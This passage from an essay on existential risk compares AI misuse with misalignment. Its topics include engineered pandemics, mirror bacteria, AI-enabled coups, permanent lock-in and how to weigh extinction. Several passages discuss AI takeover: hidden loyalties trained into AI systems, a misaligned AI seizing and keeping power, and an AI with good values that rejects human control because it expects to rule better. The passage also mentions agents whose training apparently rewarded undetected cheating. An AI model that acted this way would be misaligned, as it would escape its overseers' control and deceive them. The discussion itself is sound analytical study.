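Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, rejects the idea that engineers can't outdo nature, pointing out in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that they already make materials stronger than any found in nature. Scientists have also used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and some of these worked better than the natural ones. This is good evidence that design can beat evolution at a narrow task, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because a disease that killed nearly everyone would have to spread through populations that were trying to stop it. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, but did not suggest that such a pandemic would kill everyone.

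Ord's *The Precipice* gives one of the higher published estimates, about a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over a century. That is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100. Part of the gap arises because Ord also counts a permanent collapse with survivors, but a difference that large must also reflect disagreement about the risk.

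### One attempt among many

Defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs only one success. This matters more the likelier a given pandemic is to kill everyone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives that likelihood from the tournament's forecasts, assuming that extinction by an engineered pathogen is impossible today and becomes possible later. Once it is possible, the superforecasters' answers imply that an engineered pandemic would have a 0.2% chance of causing extinction, and the experts' answers imply 3.9%.

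If ten such engineered pandemics occurred, each with the same independent chance of causing extinction, the total risk of extinction would be 2% using the superforecasters' estimate and 33% using the experts'. The experts' forecasts imply a 0.58% chance of such a pandemic each year, or one every 170 years on average, so ten would take about 1,700 years. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a 0.08% chance each year, or one every 1,250 years. Repeated attacks would make extinction likely within a century only if they became far more common than either group expected.

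Each attempt would also affect the chances of later ones. After one engineered pandemic, governments would probably spend heavily on surveillance and protective equipment, making later attacks less likely to succeed. But a society that had just lost a tenth of its people might be less able to defend itself, and a second attack soon after the first would be especially dangerous. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

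### Mirror life

The most serious biological challenge to the usual limits is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from only one form and its proteins from only one form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to recognise the bacterium.

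In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms. In the central passage, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024), they judged that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences, and they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The warning is more persuasive because, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several members of the group had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

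If the scientists are right, mirror bacteria would weaken two of the main arguments against extinction. Sealing off an island protects well against a disease that spreads from person to person, but much less against one that lives in the wider environment and also attacks crops and livestock. Extinction also would not depend on the attacker surviving, because the bacteria would keep spreading unaided. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) describes possible irreversible harm to people, animals and plants, and considers even pandemics and widespread wars poor comparisons. RAND's 2025 study did not include mirror bacteria in its three scenarios, so its conclusions about pathogens may not apply to them.

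Even the warning does not predict extinction. The scientists described lethal infections in many species, including ours, as a scenario they could not rule out, but they gave it no probability, and such infections need not kill every human. The Straits Times notes that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop disagreed about the danger. Some stressed how uncertain the subject is, and one point raised was that natural barriers may limit progress towards a mirror organism that can reproduce.

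Estimates of when mirror life could be created vary too. The 2024 group thought it was at least a decade away. Moulange, who considers mirror life an extinction-level concern, told Wiblin that some leading biologists worry AI could make it possible sooner. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it. Wiblin suggested in the interview that for now AI would meaningfully help only a state programme, because the science is so difficult.

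Only part of the risk from mirror life belongs under misuse, so an analyst who counts all of it there will overstate the risk from misuse. A terrorist who released mirror bacteria on purpose would clearly be misusing any AI that had helped make them. But if a curious scientist used AI to create the bacteria and let them escape by accident, the disaster would be neither misuse nor misalignment.

### Cyberattacks, wars and unknown weapons

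80,000 Hours thinks that weapons developed with AI could cause human extinction, but it does not expect even the most damaging cyberattack to come close to doing so directly. The greater danger is that a cyberattack could trigger a nuclear launch or give a malicious group information it needs for a biological weapon.

RAND's findings weaken the nuclear half of this argument. If firing every existing warhead would leave survivors, a cyberattack that caused a nuclear war would too. The biological half depends on whether anything the attackers might steal could kill everyone, which leads back to the dispute between Manheim and Moulange.

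War between great powers could cause extinction even if nobody wanted it, so the objection that few attackers want everyone dead does not apply. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at one in three and thinks it would be more likely to cause extinction if the countries involved had new weapons of mass destruction. Each government might use its weapons to avoid defeat, and the combined effect could be worse than any of them intended. Extinction would still require weapons considerably worse than the ones RAND examined.

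Nobody can say what those weapons would be. 80,000 Hours notes that scientists first described nuclear weapons in theory only twelve years before the United States used them, so a short warning would not be unusual. It also cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 from unforeseen human-made dangers. An estimate for unknown technologies is nearly impossible to check, and past fears give some reason to be cautious about it. Researchers in 1942 considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists later examined whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could destroy the planet. Neither happened, but these cases show only that some alarming ideas are wrong. We could not look back on a fear of this kind that had come true, because no one would have survived.

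### What evidence would change minds

Manheim and Dickens disagree less than they seem to. Manheim's doubts are about the near term, and Dickens agrees that nobody can build an extinction-level pathogen today. They could both be right if the risk is tiny over the next five years and larger by the end of the century. Estimates of extinction risk from misuse therefore need to state the period they cover, even more than most estimates do.

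The disagreement over whether any organism could both reach and kill nearly everyone is harder to resolve. For mirror life, scientists can study part of this question without creating the organism, for example by testing how immune systems respond to harmless mirror-image molecules. Strong responses would be reassuring, and repeated failures to respond would support the 2024 warning. Speakers at the National Academies workshop called for a research agenda to narrow the disagreement between experts. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, still describe mirror life as hypothetical, so the evidence will be indirect for some years.

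Evidence on isolation would be easier to collect. Governments could find out how many communities can feed themselves, keep outsiders away and manage without imported medicine for several years. If thousands could, extinction by a disease that spreads between people would look very unlikely. If nearly all ran out of something essential within months, the 80 million people in the example above who never caught the disease would be in much more danger than the arithmetic suggests.

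The most useful evidence about attackers' motives is probably secret. If police and intelligence services carefully counted the attackers who wanted to kill everyone, rather than very many people, their figure could replace the invented figure of one in 50 used earlier. Even if the count were low, the risk could rise in later decades because more people could become able to act on such a wish.

It would be inconsistent to dismiss extinction from misuse because the necessary weapon does not exist yet, while accepting extinction from misalignment, which would require AI systems that do not exist yet either. The better reason to think misalignment is the larger extinction risk is that an AI in control could keep trying after its first attempt failed. That reason would be much weaker if mirror bacteria proved as dangerous as the 2024 group fears, or if AI systems that can run without people became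 available to anyone who wanted everyone dead.

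## Whether misuse could cause a permanent loss short of extinction

Misuse could also be existential without killing everyone if someone used AI to take permanent control of the whole world. This would require only AI systems that obey whoever controls them and a regime that never falls, not a weapon that could reach people on every island.

### From obedient AI to a seizure of power

Rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state, and workers to produce enough to pay for it all. Any of these groups can bring a ruler down by refusing to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and gave up within three days, partly because military units would not attack the Russian parliament.

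AI could remove this check by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a coup needs from thousands to a few. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines this problem. The danger begins when AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and governments adopt them because they are cheap and capable. A president could then insist that military systems obey the president personally. An engineer at the company that builds them could train a hidden loyalty into them, or the company's leaders could keep its most capable systems for themselves.

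Someone who took over one country would not yet rule the world, but AI could make that next step easier. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that once AI speeds up AI research, even a small lead could become decisive. He expects one country or alliance to end up far stronger than all the others, and whoever controlled it might then control everyone.

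Samuel Martin is more doubtful in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Martin rates stable worldwide totalitarianism as implausible because totalitarian states have been rare and there is no good evidence that AI would give them an extreme advantage over other systems. But their rarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because rulers have always needed cooperation and AI might end that need. A takeover also doesn't require dictatorships in general to outcompete democracies. In one of Martin's own scenarios, a single company builds an obedient superintelligence, fears that a rival will do the same, and takes over the world to prevent it.

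A coup also depends on the AI staying obedient. The coup's leaders would have to put AI systems in charge of weapons and police, with few people left to check on those systems. A misaligned system could seize power on the leaders' behalf and then keep it. That outcome would require both misuse and misalignment.

### Institutions that AI enforces

If the regime later falls, a takeover may turn out to be a recoverable catastrophe. MacAskill explains how a regime might avoid falling, drawing on an argument by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant power that wanted to fix a constitution for ever could:

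- train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal
- give that system authority over all police and military AI, and have it stop anyone from building disloyal systems
- store copies in many places, so that no single attack could destroy it
- reload the original from time to time, to check whether the working systems have drifted from their goals

Two rival countries could create much the same lock-in with a treaty if each could verify the other's AI systems, so it doesn't require a single world ruler.

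MacAskill cites Mary I and Elizabeth I of England as evidence that people in power try to entrench their beliefs. Mary had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years on the throne, and Elizabeth soon outlawed the Mass. Their reigns also show how easily a ruler's death can undo such an attempt. MacAskill argues that technology could remove this cause of change and most others. The table lists his proposed mechanisms alongside some reasons for doubt.

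| What has ended regimes | What might prevent it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Medicine ends ageing, or an AI imitates the ruler's mind | A ruler's aims can change over a long life |
| The next generation wants something else | Rulers choose the preferences of AI systems, and eventually of children | Nobody can yet shape values that precisely |
| Soldiers or citizens rebel | AI systems replace soldiers and watch citizens | The AI systems might not stay loyal |
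| New technology upsets the balance of power | Researchers run out of major discoveries | That could take a very long time |
| A foreign power invades | One power rules the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack | Attackers eventually overcame castles and trenches |

MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime would face no succession crisis and probably no mutiny.

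### Whether such a regime could last

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that living forever does not keep values stable. Companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but it still decays. Hanson also doubts that a single power would take over the world, and he thinks one that did would still face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

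In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist questions whether oppression could last over evolutionary time, since this would mean that the oppressed species never changed biologically, not even by becoming better at resisting.

Hanson's examples show that immortality alone is not enough to make a regime permanent. They count less against the AI-enforced constitution, because a company cannot bring back its founder, unchanged, to inspect the current managers, as the regime could with its original AI. That inspection might still fail, because after a thousand years the original AI would be judging situations its trainers never imagined, and it might have no clear answer about what the constitution required. The biological objection seems weaker, since evolution is slow and a regime that could design its subjects could stop it.

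For a regime to be permanent, its chance of falling each year has to keep shrinking. A regime with a constant 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. MacAskill suggests that rulers could overcome this through "lock-in escape velocity", where those who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

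Even this may not be enough. If each stage carries a 20% chance of collapse, the regime has an 11% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance halves at every stage, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the regime has a 65% chance of never falling. Someone living in the regime's first century could hardly tell which of these two cases applied.

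MacAskill acknowledges that a dictator might also choose to give up power or have a change of heart. He thinks both are less likely than they sound, because dictators usually want to keep power and never have to hear a good argument against their own views. On Greaves's expected-value reading of existential catastrophe, a slim chance of reform would still not make the loss recoverable.

Some sceptics make the broader claim that the effects of nearly everything people do now will fade over long periods, with extinction the only exception. MacAskill replies that this would also undermine concern about AI takeover. AI systems that took over would probably build their own civilisation, so calling takeover a lasting loss means judging that their civilisation would be worse than ours. If people can make that judgement, they can presumably also judge whether a world under one dictator would be worse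 than a free one.

An analyst who treats every AI takeover as permanent and every human takeover as temporary needs evidence for the difference, since the same technology could entrench both. MacAskill guesses that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future might be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

### Human rulers compared with AI rulers

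If both human and AI takeovers could last, which is worse depends on what each ruler would do with the world. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking a human ruler would be worse. He calls the piece a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, and everyday life sometimes still rewards them. Developers, by contrast, train AI systems to be helpful, honest and kind, and can monitor their behaviour and even their reasoning far more closely than society can monitor a person.

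But average people and average AI systems may not be the ones that seize power. A person who takes over the world is probably unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and if an AI does so, its training failed in some important way. Davidson thinks this selection makes the AI case look worse, because AI values are more uncertain and the worst of them could be very bad. The invented scores below rate how good a future each ruler would create, from 0 to 100.

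| Ruler | Good values (80% of cases) | Bad values (20% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Human | 60 | 30 | 54 |

AI is better on average, but if only rulers with bad values seize power, an AI takeover scores 0 and a human takeover scores 30.

Davidson then partly reverses this point. He thinks whether an AI seizes power depends more on whether it accepts limits on its behaviour than on what it ultimately wants. Developers might give an AI good values but fail to make it accept human control, and it might then take over because it expected to run the world better. If more than a third of AI takeovers were like this, AI takeovers would score above 30 on average, which would make them better than human takeovers, assuming every human who seized power had bad values.

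He also thinks humans are more likely to be cruel. A dictator might torture people for revenge or pleasure, whereas an AI with strange aims would have no such motive. MacAskill has a similar worry about the personalities of aspiring dictators, and Martin notes that the worst totalitarian outcomes could involve so much suffering that they would be worse than extinction. A ruler who caused such an outcome would need a score below zero in the table. But Davidson points out that ruthless people often harm others to gain something, and a ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth would have less to gain.

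Another of Davidson's reasons is that an AI able to take over the world would probably be too competent to make enormous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powers. This seems the weakest part of his case. He concedes that a human ruler could follow AI advice, and someone who had just conquered the world with AI would have ready access to it. Competence also makes a ruler with bad aims more dangerous.

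The case for preferring a human ruler to an AI is that human values are familiar. Most people enjoy friendship, love and games, and even a selfish dictator would probably leave some room for them. An AI might fill the world with something that no human would value. Davidson doubts that AI aims would be so alien, because AI systems and people seem to share many concepts. But he admits that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. An AI devoted to finishing tasks and using resources efficiently might create a future with little of value to people.

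OpenAI's agents, whose training apparently rewarded undetected cheating, fit that warning better than they fit the picture of AI as kinder than humans. But they did not rule anything, and there is little evidence about how any ruler would behave with absolute power. So there is little basis for assuming that either kind of takeover is many times worse than the other.

### Wars and gradual decay

Misuse could also cause a permanent loss by damaging civilisation so badly that it never recovers. Martin rates three groups of scenarios for plausibility and for severity, which is how likely a scenario is to be existential if it happens.

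| Scenarios | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High |
| Stable totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | High | Moderate to low |

Martin calls the underlying scores intuitive first judgements and considers war the biggest threat overall. In one scenario, the United States and China race to build advanced AI while their dispute over Taiwan worsens. China invades, and both sides use drone swarms, biological weapons and new nuclear weapons in a war that lasts a minute and may leave the planet uninhabitable. In another, a faulty Russian monitoring system raises a false alarm during a military exercise, NATO strikes first, and the fighting turns nuclear.

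Analysts can base a probability on past wars, as Martin says, but those wars are also evidence that countries can recover. Germany and Japan were rich countries again within a few decades of 1945. A war with survivors would be existential only if something stopped them from rebuilding.

In one of Martin's decay scenarios, AI gives millions of people the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, terrorists attack almost continuously, and each attempt to rebuild becomes harder because nobody can take the knowledge back. This explains permanent collapse better than a single war does, but a collapsed society might also lose the laboratories, computers and electricity that the attackers rely on, which would give survivors a chance to recover.

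The other decay scenarios are milder. In one, hackers release a computer virus that spreads through banks, hospitals and armed forces, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. Martin thinks such harms are unlikely to be existential by themselves but could make other disasters more likely.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) takes this kind of damage more seriously. It distinguishes decisive risks, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

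The paper's main example is set in 2035. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, and criminals break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens constantly, trust in institutions has fallen, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. A healthy society might cope with the blackouts, but this one has lost much of its ability to respond.

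The chance that a grid attack causes permanent collapse depends on the condition of society when it happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack of this size has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse in a healthy society and a 2% chance in a badly weakened one, and that society has a 30% chance of being badly weakened when the attack comes. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%, almost seven times what an analyst would estimate by considering only a healthy society.

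Nobody knows the real figures, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need models of how these disruptions interact and ways to recognise an approaching tipping point. The argument is persuasive that societies are fragile, but less persuasive that the damage would be permanent, because blackouts and distrust could kill many people without preventing later generations from building new power stations and governments.

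Gradual change seems a more plausible route to a lasting dictatorship. In Martin's scenario "Freedom in Security", Western governments build a vast surveillance system to stop terrorists and rogue AI, and never dismantle it. No coup takes place, and each new power looks like a reasonable response to a real danger. The scenario also shows how safeguards can conflict, since surveillance that prevents misuse by terrorists can make it easier for governments to misuse AI themselves.

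### Whether seizures of power count as misuse

Whether misuse can be existential depends partly on how misuse is defined. Martin counts catastrophes that result from human decisions about AI, including seizures of power and a war that begins with a false alarm. A definition that requires an intention to do harm would exclude the accidental war and much of the decay, but would still include a deliberate seizure of power. Shah and colleagues' narrower definition would exclude a takeover by an AI company's own leaders.

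Suppose an analyst makes these estimates for the rest of the century, with no overlap between them:

- outsiders using weapons cause an existential catastrophe: 0.5%
- a small group takes over the world: 10%, with one takeover in five becoming permanent, which gives 2%
- accidental wars and decay cause an existential catastrophe: 1%
- misalignment causes an existential catastrophe: 2%

| What counts as misuse | Existential misuse | Existential misalignment |
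|---|---|---|
| Attacks by outsiders | 0.5% | 2% |
| Attacks by outsiders and seizures of power | 2.5% | 2% |
| All harmful human decisions about AI | 3.5% | 2% |

The risk from misalignment is four times the risk from misuse in the first row and smaller in the other two. People who say that misuse is rarely existential may be thinking only of terrorists.

Even with seizures of power included, the ranking of misuse and misalignment depends on how long those seizures last. With these figures, and counting only outsiders' attacks and seizures of power as misuse, misuse is the larger existential risk if more than 15% of human takeovers would be permanent.

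## Weighing extinction against catastrophes people recover from

Calling a catastrophe existential does not establish how much worse it is than one people recover from. In the best-known comparison, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers three outcomes, which are peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

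Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction might cut off nearly all of human history. He expected two different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, and would count as a loss the happiness of everyone who never got to live. Others care little about that sum but value science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries.

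He seems to have been right about most people. The British Psychological Society describes a study that gave 1,251 members of the British public versions of his comparison. In the basic version, the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people, and fewer than a quarter of respondents thought the step from 80% to 100% was the bigger one. People who only count deaths would not think so either, because the first 80% is four times as many people as the last 20%.

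### The severity weight

To put numbers on Parfit's comparison, let D be the direct harm of a catastrophe, F the value of the future that people would have if they recovered, and q the chance that they never do. The expected loss is D + qF. Extinction rules out recovery, so its loss is its own direct harm plus the whole of F. The severity weight is the ratio of the two losses:

weight = (D of extinction + F) ÷ (D of the lesser catastrophe + qF)

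Suppose the lesser catastrophe kills 10 million people and extinction kills all 8.2 billion now alive. If an analyst counts only present deaths, F is zero and one extinction weighs as much as 8.2 billion ÷ 10 million = 820 lesser catastrophes. If F is so large that the direct deaths hardly matter, F cancels and the weight is about 1/q, or 100 when q is 1%.

| Value of F, in lives | Weight if q is 1% | Weight if q is 0.01% |
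|---|---|---|
| 0 | 820 | 820 |
| 1 billion | 460 | 911 |
| 40 billion | 118 | 3,443 |
| 10¹⁶ (10 million billion) | 100 | 10,000 |

The weight in the middle column falls as the future becomes more valuable because the lesser catastrophe also carries a 1% chance of losing that future. If the future is enormous, that chance is far worse than the 10 million deaths. Counting the future raises the weight only if q is below 10 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.12%.

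A q of 1% is probably too high for a disaster of this size, since the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people and civilisation continued. It is more plausible for a disaster that kills billions. In the earlier example of a $10 million grant, preventing extinction was the better choice only if the weight was above 2,000, which requires q to be below 1 in 2,000 when F dominates.

Parfit's 99% war is different because its direct harm is already close to that of extinction. If F is zero, extinction is only 1.01 times as bad as the war. If F dominates and q is 10%, extinction is ten times as bad. When F dominates, going from peace to the war loses about qF, and going from the war to extinction loses about (1 − q)F more. Parfit's ranking of the second step as the bigger one therefore requires both a long future and survivors who would probably recover.

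The weight given to extinction can decide whether misuse or misalignment is the larger risk. Suppose a misuse catastrophe that kills 10 million people is 200 times as likely as extinction from misalignment. Misuse is the larger risk if extinction counts as 100 times as bad as that catastrophe, but misalignment is larger if extinction counts as 820 times as bad.

### Whether people would recover

Very little research exists on whether humanity would survive and rebuild after a collapse. Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and judges whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

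| Immediate deaths | Other damage | Survivors | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

After the mildest of these catastrophes, survivors could live on stored food for one to ten years while they learned to farm and fish. Probably 1 to 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. Repopulating the planet might take only 100 to 1,000 people, and Rodriguez notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people 600 to 800 years ago.

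Survivors would also live in many separate groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99%, the chance is 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would be so likely to die out. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

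Rodriguez acknowledges that the assumption of independence is the weak point. It is reasonable for droughts and local wars, less reasonable for a worldwide winter, and unreasonable for an AI system that hunts survivors everywhere. So q could be much higher after an attack by a misaligned AI than after a terrorist attack with the same initial death toll.

Recovery also requires more than avoiding extinction. Rodriguez leaves out permanent stagnation, lasting dystopia and a second catastrophe, all of which belong in q. The historical record is mildly reassuring. A Happier World, a video series based partly on MacAskill's work, points out that Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, and Europe within two centuries of the Black Death. Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its population. But no recorded collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's population,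 and Hiroshima could get help from undamaged places. Survivors of a global collapse might also struggle to rebuild industry, because people have already burned much of the easily accessible coal.

If the value of the future depends on how many people live in it, then whether the population grows back also matters. On this view, if the population settled permanently at 80 million, the future would be about 99% less valuable, even if people regained every technology they had lost.

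Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of societies that fell apart or survived disaster. In a comment on A Happier World's script, Belfield says that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be permanent, although nobody can rule out either. Belfield thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's.

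Worse values after a recovery add a term to the formula. If they make the future worth a fraction s less than it would have been, the expected loss is D + qF + (1 − q)sF. With q at 1% and s at 2%, the loss from worse values is almost twice the loss from failed recovery. When F is much larger than D, the weight on extinction relative to a recoverable catastrophe falls from 100 to about 34. This favours working on misuse if misuse causes most of the catastrophes that people recover from.

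MacAskill argues, in the discussion below Michelle Hutchinson's essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days* (2026), that even extinction might not destroy all of F. If an engineered pandemic killed everyone, he thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. An AI takeover would also leave a civilisation behind, and he thinks it more than 50% likely, perhaps 80% or more, that humans would survive a takeover until after 2100. If the successors' future were half as good as ours, either disaster would destroy only half of F.

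### Bostrom's rule and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that makes a severity weight unnecessary. Under this rule, people acting for the good of everyone, including future generations, should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A disaster with survivors then matters only through q, while extinction and permanent dictatorship count equally. The rule favours work on misalignment if most misuse is recoverable, but not if human takeovers are likely to last.

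MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They argue that it depends on assuming that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. Only the chance of reaching a good future would then matter. But if many futures lie in between, people can also do great good or harm by changing how good the future is.

The formula below separates these effects. P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid one. The letter x marks the action being evaluated, and b marks a baseline in which the time or money is wasted. The formula assigns a value of zero to a future with an existential catastrophe.

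(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making an existential catastrophe less likely, and the part after it is the gain from making the future better.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Governments can remove the danger by forming a strong world government, which cuts the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it also permanently increases authoritarian control and reduces cultural and moral diversity, which makes the future 5% less valuable. Setting K_b at 100 gives:

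- gain from preventing extinction: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1
- loss from a worse future: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5
- net effect: −4

The world government lowers the value of a good future by 4%, yet under Bostrom's rule it should be chosen. It would be worthwhile only if the extinction risk it removed were above 5%. Like the surveillance in Martin's scenario, it reduces misuse by outsiders but increases misuse by those in power.

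A defender of Bostrom's rule can say that one invented case does not refute a rule of thumb. Lasting changes as mild as 5% may also be rare. A regime that could make its institutions permanent might well destroy most of the future's value, which the rule already counts as an existential catastrophe. The rule also has a political advantage, because rival governments could agree to avoid extinction much more easily than they could agree on the values of a future civilisation.

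Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible one over time, in which case a 5% loss would fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. They also expect rival groups to divide the resources of space among themselves. The future could then be anywhere between worthless and ideal, depending on how much each group controlled.

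The result depends heavily on whether a change in institutions would last. If the 5% loss has only a 1 in 10 chance of being permanent, the expected loss is 0.5 percentage points and the world government has a net benefit of 0.5 points. At a 1 in 5 chance, the benefit and the expected loss are equal. Hutchinson shares the sceptics' intuition that little except extinction has lasting effects, but doubts that this intuition is a good guide to a world with advanced AI.

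MacAskill and Assadi point out that, on that intuition, the goal would be the survival of any civilisation that began with humans, even one that AI systems had taken over, and pursuing it would not lead to work on alignment. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would still matter. Scepticism about lasting change therefore favours preventing extinction from misuse, while MacAskill and Assadi's own view favours more work on misuse by those in power.

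Others may agree with them. At a summit on existential security in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants to rank nine areas of work. The 16 who answered put AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. He warns that the sample was tiny and probably not representative.

### How long the future might be

F may be much smaller than Parfit's billion years suggest. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines a simple model, due to Ord, in which each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets this century's value with probability 1 − r, the next century's with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore v(1 − r)/r. If r is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries. If r is 20%, close to what Ord and some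 others estimate for this century, the future is worth four centuries.

Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but cannot change the risk in later centuries:

- The chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
- Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r.
- The gain is fr × v/r = fv.

Since f cannot be more than 1, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the future that prevention would save, and these two effects cancel out.

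With 10 billion lives a century and a 20% risk, F is about 40 billion lives. Lowering F from 10¹⁶ lives to 40 billion cuts the weight in the table above from 10,000 to 3,443 if q is 0.01%, and raises it slightly if q is 1%.

Thorstad (2023) uses similar reasoning in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* against a well-known claim of Bostrom's. Bostrom argued that if the Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is right, but the result holds only if avoiding one danger secures the whole billion-year future. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk would have to be below about two in a million per century.

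This can change which projects look worthwhile. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modeled spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its original level. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes and assumes the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, which raises the cost to $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. But the biosecurity figures include only the benefit of preventing extinction, and the same spending would also prevent smaller pandemics.

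Thorstad's limit no longer holds if the risk later falls. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops permanently to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably not survive that long, whatever people do now. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on safety makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left.

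Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the risk will fall because richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad doubts this because new technology creates most of the danger and each country would rather leave the cost of safety to others. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

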